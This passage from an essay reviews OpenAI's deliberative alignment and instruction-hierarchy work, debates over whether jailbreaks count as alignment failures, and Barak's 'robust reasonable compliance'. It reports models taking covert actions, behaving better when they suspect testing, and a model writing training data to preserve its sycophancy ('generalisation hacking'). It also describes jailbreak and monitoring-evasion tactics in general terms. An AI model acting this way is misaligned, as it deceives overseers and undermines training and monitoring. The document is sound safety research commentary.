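The results were worse for StrongREJECT-style harmful questions. The attacking model often found a wording for which an answer would not clearly be a violation, and in some settings more thinking did not lower the attacker's success rate. Human graders struggled with these cases too. For example, if someone asks for help plagiarizing an essay, it is hard to say when general information about plagiarism becomes practical help.

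Zaremba and colleagues compare the written policy to the law and the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law reliably, but doesn't let the judge repair a law full of loopholes. They list four requirements for a robust model: it can tell the parts of its input apart, including instructions of different rank; a policy exists; the model knows the policy; and it can apply the policy to unfamiliar cases. Thinking time helps only with the last requirement. Hierarchy training addresses the first, and the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment teaches the model the policy, but training on a policy can't fill the gaps in it.

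The clearest gains came on tasks where nobody could dispute what the rule required. This is awkward for jailbreak defence because ordinary jailbreaks often exploit such disputes. The researchers also introduced an attack that targets the model's reasoning by trying to make the model think less.

### Tests by other researchers

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer thinking also makes smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, as long as the attacker sees only the final answer. When the attacker could also see the reasoning, more thinking consistently made the models less robust. A natural explanation is that a longer chain of thought has more places for forbidden information to appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. ChatGPT showed users a summary of o1's reasoning, and OpenAI recognized that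 these summaries could violate its policies.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that the benefit also fades when attackers can use a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, or can attack through images and other non-text inputs. It also reports that extra computation can still help in these cases. Few attackers have gradient access to OpenAI's closed models, but anyone who downloads an open model has it.

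*STAIR* (2025) attempts to reproduce deliberative alignment on open reasoning models, most of which initially could not resist even simple harmful questions. The researchers took 25,000 safety-related prompts, had o1-preview draft safety policies, organized the policies by hand, and fine-tuned two models on the resulting reasoning. The models refused more of the simple harmful questions but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. A model trained with STAIR, the researchers' own method, resisted jailbreaks better.

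I would not read this as a refutation, and neither should anyone comparing the two methods.

 

The reproduction used only supervised fine-tuning, with model-written policies, and omitted the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to refine the model's reasoning. Similar training has made other open reasoning models considerably safer with little loss of reasoning ability. Examples of policy-based reasoning are probably enough to teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests, but not to resist attacks.

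Other researchers question whether models should be taught detailed rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that safety principles written only as code-like rules can make a model too strict or too brittle, and therefore less helpful. Its alternative, case-augmented deliberative alignment, gives the model simpler rules along with worked cases. The model then learns by reinforcement from safety reasoning it generated itself. The paper reports better resistance to attacks and less over-refusal, with general usefulness preserved. Cases seem well suited to the loopholes that Zaremba and colleagues encountered, since a case can show how a vague rule applies when more thinking about its wording would not.

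Deliberative alignment starts from a model that complies with every request. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to that base model and uses the attribution to make answers safer at inference time. If the attribution is correct, the training adds a way of reasoning but doesn't fully remove the base model's tendencies.

### From judging requests to judging answers

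OpenAI found a weakness in how it had applied the method. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. o3 answered in full the prompt that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the other, which was slightly blunter. In the reasoning excerpts OpenAI published, o3 mentioned the policy only for the blunter prompt.

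Teaching a model a policy does little good if nothing in the prompt leads the model to consult it. Ranking instructions has the same limitation. Yuan and colleagues blame the emphasis on refusal, because it trains a model to classify the user's intent, which the user can hide.

Their replacement, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes what they reward. In fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

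r = h · s.

A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal earns little because its helpfulness score, h, is low. This discourages the model from over-refusing as a shortcut, which the IH-Challenge tasks also guard against. To match this scoring, OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to judge a response by whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm.

This should help against some jailbreaks, because a harmful question is easier to disguise than a usable answer to it. Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts. The new training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was plainly malicious. Safe responses to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale,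 because the model now offered alternatives instead of refusing outright. However, the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and no attacker revised them after each failure, so the results are better evidence about ambiguous requests than about determined jailbreaking.

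## What OpenAI's staff and documents say about jailbreaks and alignment

OpenAI's researchers have measured how often jailbreaks succeed, but whether a successful jailbreak is an alignment failure depends on what alignment means. The fullest answer from anyone at the company is Boaz Barak's essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which appeared a month after the deliberative alignment paper he co-wrote. He says the opinions are his own, not OpenAI's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, gave him comments, but Barak notes that they don't necessarily endorse any of it.

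### Alignment as compliance

Barak defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" with a written specification, and rejects the idea that an aligned AI is one that loves humanity. He argues that countries and companies run on long rulebooks, with courts to settle the contradictions, and that nobody derives their decisions from one or two moral axioms. A model that reasoned from axioms might conclude that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best for everyone.

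Compliance is reasonable if the model follows the specification to the letter where it is clear, and elsewhere follows its spirit as an ordinary juror would understand it. Barak's example is the logician Kurt Gödel, who claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. A good model would notice such a loophole but have the sense not to use it. Many jailbreaks are arguments that some rule doesn't apply this time, so a model that complies reasonably would already resist some of them.

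Compliance is robust if it holds even when an adversary supplies part of the model's input. Barak thinks the stakes are low when the adversary is the chatbot's user, who at worst learns something already available online, such as how to cook meth. They are much higher for agents, which read text from many parties with conflicting interests and can act on it.

By this definition, a jailbreak is an alignment failure because the model has broken its specification, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model has bad values. Barak doesn't state this conclusion explicitly, but it follows from the definition and puts him close to the coverage reading, in which safety training didn't cover the input. He also suggests defining alignment as doing the right thing "even when you are out of the training distribution."

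He also admits that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance. For high-stakes uses, he wants developers to be able to raise reliability to any number of "nines", and he compares AI with commercial aviation, where about one flight in 16 million has a fatal accident (seven nines). OpenAI's o1 gave safe responses to 92% of difficult harmful requests (one nine) in a test where no attacker adapted to its refusals. In a later reply to readers, Barak wrote that chatbots already mostly do the reasonable thing, but not reliably under adversarial input.

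### Detection and refusal

Partly for this reason, Barak thinks detecting dangerous users matters more than refusing them. Someone who seriously wants to build a biological weapon won't give up after a refusal. People with good and bad purposes also often ask the same question. For a given biology question, perhaps 90% have a good purpose and 10% a bad one. Companies can flag suspicious requests more freely than they can refuse them, since a flag doesn't harm the honest user.

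Barak's main argument is about repeated attempts. An attacker who is trying to get past a refusal has to succeed only once, while an attacker who is trying to avoid detection has to succeed every time. Suppose that each attempt gets an answer with probability p and that a monitor notices each attempt with probability d. If the attempts are independent, then after n of them

P(at least one answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and P(never noticed) = (1 − d)ⁿ.

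If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of being detected (d), an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting an answer but only an 8% chance of going unnoticed. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the attacker is still more likely to get an answer than to go unnoticed.

Detection helps only if someone acts on the alarm before the harm occurs, and only if the company can see the conversation, which rules out models that people download and run themselves. Barak raises the conflict with privacy. He also says that the monitoring models must withstand adversarial attacks, so the unsolved problem of robustness applies to the monitors too.

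Barak reports that Zaremba's variant of the definition is "lovingly reasonable robust compliance". Zaremba wants the model to have a bias towards human welfare, so that it wouldn't blindly help users who are harming themselves. Barak thinks "reasonable" may already include that much ordinary empathy. He would let a model appeal to higher values only where the specification has gaps or ambiguities. He accepts that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and went against procedure.

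The difference could matter for jailbreaks. A model that cares about the person who might get hurt has a reason to refuse even if it doesn't recognize which rule applies. But an attacker can exploit that concern by inventing an emergency, and a model that puts clear rules first has a better defence against this.

### Barak's assessment in 2026

Barak returned to the subject in March 2026 with *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a post that Altman praised. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than data. He writes that as models become more capable, they also become more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their specifications. He doesn't think the improvement is fast enough to match the rising stakes, and he lists adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) as unsolved problems.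 He therefore still held, as he had a year earlier, that robustness is part of alignment and that developers haven't achieved it.

OpenAI published its own results that month from testing its models on scenarios drawn from the Model Spec. It believes the rising scores reflect "genuine and broad improvements in model alignment over time", with a small effect from judging older models by newer policies. OpenAI therefore also treats compliance with a specification as a measure of alignment. The test uses a small number of representative examples to cover as much of the Spec as it can, so it is a poor guide to how models behave under attack.

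Readers of Barak's post objected that a company can only train away the misalignment it observes, so its measurements would improve whether or not the models did. Barak replied that monitoring and testing are imperfect but not useless, so the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited. He relies on his belief that current models show no very significant scheming (covertly pursuing their own aims) or collusion, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. He writes that if this changed, even measuring alignment would become hard.

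Barak has been gloomier about prompt injection. According to Cakar's notes from his Harvard seminar, he worried that it would become "the buffer overflow of the 2020's." A buffer overflow is a memory error that attackers have exploited for decades. Programmers patched individual cases until they realized they needed a more fundamental solution, such as programming languages that prevent the error. Barak also told the class that many people in AI haven't learned that secrecy is a poor basis for security. Cakar's own example is OpenAI, which keeps a more detailed version of the Model Spec private so that attackers can't argue with its logic.

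### Where OpenAI files jailbreaks

OpenAI's official documents differ on how jailbreaks relate to alignment. Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, also gave a mixed answer in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He described fixing jailbreaks as a task for the ChatGPT product, but he also listed resistance to them among the research questions for superintelligent AI.

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide which safeguards a model needs if it could contribute to severe harm. When it released the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards. An appendix to that version separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model.

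The list for malicious users includes robustness to jailbreaks, and one suggested way to achieve it is "inference-time deliberation", or letting the model think before it answers. The list for misaligned models includes the instruction hierarchy and adherence to the Model Spec. OpenAI developed hierarchy training and deliberative alignment partly to stop the same attacks, but the ideas behind them are listed here under different risks.

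OpenAI doesn't completely separate jailbreaks from misalignment. Its section on misaligned models also covers a model that carries out severe harm after "subversion by an adversary", which would include an agent that obeys a planted instruction. In one proposed test of a model's values, human testers send it adversarial requests, and OpenAI would treat harmful actions in response as evidence of misalignment. This comes close to saying that some jailbreaks reveal something about a model's values. OpenAI adds that robustness can complement the safeguards against misalignment, because it limits what a misaligned model could get from another model.

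OpenAI requires only that one or more safeguards sufficiently address each plausible way malicious users could cause harm. In principle, it could release a model that people can jailbreak if OpenAI's monitoring stopped them in time. This fits Barak's preference for detection, though OpenAI's classification differs from his.

The October 2025 Model Spec divides the risks differently. It counts a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website as having "misaligned goals", alongside one that deletes every file when asked to clean up a desktop. A request for dangerous help falls under a separate risk, harmful instructions. The Spec therefore treats a successful prompt injection as a kind of misalignment and a successful jailbreak as a failure to refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, found the list reasonable but called misaligned goals a "super-category" that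 could use subdivisions. OpenAI had at first left misalignment off the list, apparently through a copyediting mistake, and Mowshowitz had watched people invent reasons why it didn't belong there.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* distinguishes human misuse from misaligned AI, and mentions alignment failures and adversarial attacks separately as things that might get past the company's defences. Yet it also calls robustness "critical to safe and aligned systems". It defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, but doesn't specify whose instructions are relevant. A jailbroken answer follows the user's instructions in violation of OpenAI's rules, which rank higher in the company's chain of command, so by that ranking the answer should count as misaligned.

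OpenAI and Anthropic treated jailbreaks as part of alignment in 2025, when they tested each other's models in what they called a pilot alignment evaluation. OpenAI's part covered jailbreaking, the instruction hierarchy, hallucination and scheming.

OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A jailbreak weakens the developer's ability to direct the model. But OpenAI grades loss-of-control risk by how autonomous and deceptive a model can be, and a chatbot can answer a forbidden question without being autonomous or deceptive. OpenAI says it still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside the new one.

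Most of the inconsistency comes from classifying jailbreaks by different criteria. When OpenAI plans safeguards, it mainly asks who wants the harm, and with a jailbreak that is the user. Barak asks whether the model followed its specification. Both criteria are sensible, but a falling jailbreak rate means something different under each. If jailbreaks are only a form of misuse, a lower rate shows little more than that the product is harder to abuse. The name "deliberative alignment" suggests that a lower rate is also evidence of alignment, but OpenAI can cite it as such only under something like Barak's definition.

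OpenAI's staff and documents also disagree somewhat about values. In its post on the Model Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Barak's position is almost the same. But in its statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI says it wants to teach models "understanding in addition to compliance", including values that no one can fully write down. Barak agrees that a model should have good values but gives them a smaller role than the statement does.

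### Whether a jailbreak counts against alignment

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argues forcefully that it does in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Suppose a developer wants a model never to say anything racist, whatever the input. If a little adversarial pressure is enough to make the model say something racist, Marks argues, the developer has failed at alignment. Like Wei and colleagues, he suspects that drives left over from pretraining are part of the cause, and he considers removing them part of alignment.

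Barak would presumably accept the conclusion. OpenAI could also reply that Marks's argument depends on the pressure being slight, and that attacks have become harder to carry out since 2023. Or it could point out that people get fooled too. A pharmacist who mistakenly accepts a well-forged prescription still cares about patients.

That comparison works for jailbreaks that deceive the model about the facts. It doesn't work for the stop sign request, where GPT-4 could identify what the user wanted and answered because the wording had changed. A pharmacist who handed over the drug because the customer rephrased the request would be more worrying than one who was deceived. Jailbreaks that work by rewording a request are better evidence against a model's alignment than ones that rely on a convincing lie, and a single success rate for both hides the difference.

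Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, the AI researchers whose essay Byrnes was answering, take the opposite view. They think it makes no sense to cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method." A commenter who defended them against Marks argued that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so a person still controls the model.

They are right that a jailbroken model is typically being obedient. Marks partly agrees, saying that the attacker succeeded at alignment where the developer failed. The response *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* goes further, conceding that people worried about extinction from AI don't make the argument from jailbreaks. These people worry about a future system that wants something different from what we want and is smart enough to hide it. Today's jailbreaks are weak evidence about such a system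 in either direction.

OpenAI could treat this as an answer to the most alarming interpretation of jailbreaks, but it offers little comfort, because the chain of command exists to settle who controls the model, and a jailbreak hands control to someone OpenAI ranked lower. With prompt injection, control passes to a stranger the user never meant to involve. The attacker can also be an AI, like the one OpenAI used to train GPT-5 Mini-R. If one model can jailbreak another that is supposed to be monitoring it, people may lose control of both.

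### Whether following rules makes a model aligned

Zvi Mowshowitz expects deliberative alignment to work well for what he calls mundane safety, which includes refusing the right requests. But he writes that it would frighten him badly if it were OpenAI's main alignment strategy. This objection would apply even if nobody could jailbreak the model.

He compares it to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. This is good advice if the two of you already agree about what is right and the manual reflects it. The extra thought will help an aligned model make fewer mistakes, but it will also help a model that isn't aligned do the wrong thing more effectively.

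The training procedure also concerns Mowshowitz because the model produces its own examples and a model judges them, so an error in the written rules, or in the model's attitude to them, could grow with each step. OpenAI checks the results against human evaluations outside the training loop, but he thinks this catches roughly the same problems as older methods. A highly capable model might also find that deception is the best way to achieve the goal it was given, and the training would at most prevent the deception that the rules forbid.

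Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that the written reasoning shows what the model is really thinking. His history teacher used to grade students on a "reflection" about how they had done their homework, and the students wrote that they had sought out primary sources when they had used Wikipedia. A smarter model might likewise write its chain of thought to satisfy the grader. Alexander grants that current models still depend on their reasoning and can't think as well without it.

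OpenAI says that deliberative alignment helps but isn't a complete solution, that no training can cover every possible behaviour, and that it relies on several layers of defence. Barak could also reply that reasonable compliance was never supposed to mean following the letter of the rules. He has said that what excites him most about deliberative alignment is that it improves as models become more capable.

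These replies address the charge that the rules are too rigid or incomplete, but not the possibility of a model that understands the rules perfectly and has other aims, since greater capability helps that model too. Barak's definition covers this case in principle, because a model that complies only when someone is watching isn't complying robustly. It is an empirical question whether deliberative alignment produces compliance that lasts when nobody is watching.

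### The anti-scheming experiment

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) comes closest to testing how far learned rules influence a model when there is no forbidden request to refuse. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Nobody jailbreaks the model in these situations, and it has to decide for itself whether to be open about what it is doing.

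The researchers wrote a short specification that forbids covert actions and strategic deception and tells the model to share its reasoning and bring conflicts to a human. They then applied deliberative alignment to o3 and o4-mini, using these rules in place of a content policy. To see whether the training carried over, they tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike the training data, grouped into 26 evaluations.

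Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This drop is much larger than one would expect if the models had only memorized which requests to refuse. It is probably OpenAI's best evidence that reasoning from written rules affects more than refusals.

However, the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested for alignment. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness affected behaviour. Models took covert actions less often when they believed they were being tested, and more often when they didn't. The researchers couldn't rule out that awareness of testing partly explained the improvement.

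Signs of a test may improve a model's behavior simply by prompting it to apply the rules, which would fit the coverage reading, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model has a hidden goal. Either way, anyone deciding whether to trust the model has the same practical problem, because the 0.4% rate comes from tests and the rate in ordinary use could be higher by an unknown amount.

The researchers also applied the method to models that they had trained to have hidden goals. It helped somewhat, but they still found misbehaviour in further adversarial testing. They left out the hardest case, in which a model recognizes that it is in alignment training and actively resists.

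Other researchers have since built a small version of that case, which they call "generalisation hacking". They told a Qwen model how deliberative alignment works and had it write training examples that cited the rules and would pass the filters, but would preserve its tendency to flatter users. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these examples, the model cheated less on the kind of task it had trained on but flattered users at least as much as before. The researchers instructed the model to do this and omitted the reinforcement learning stage, so they showed that the method has this weakness, but not that any model would exploit it unprompted.
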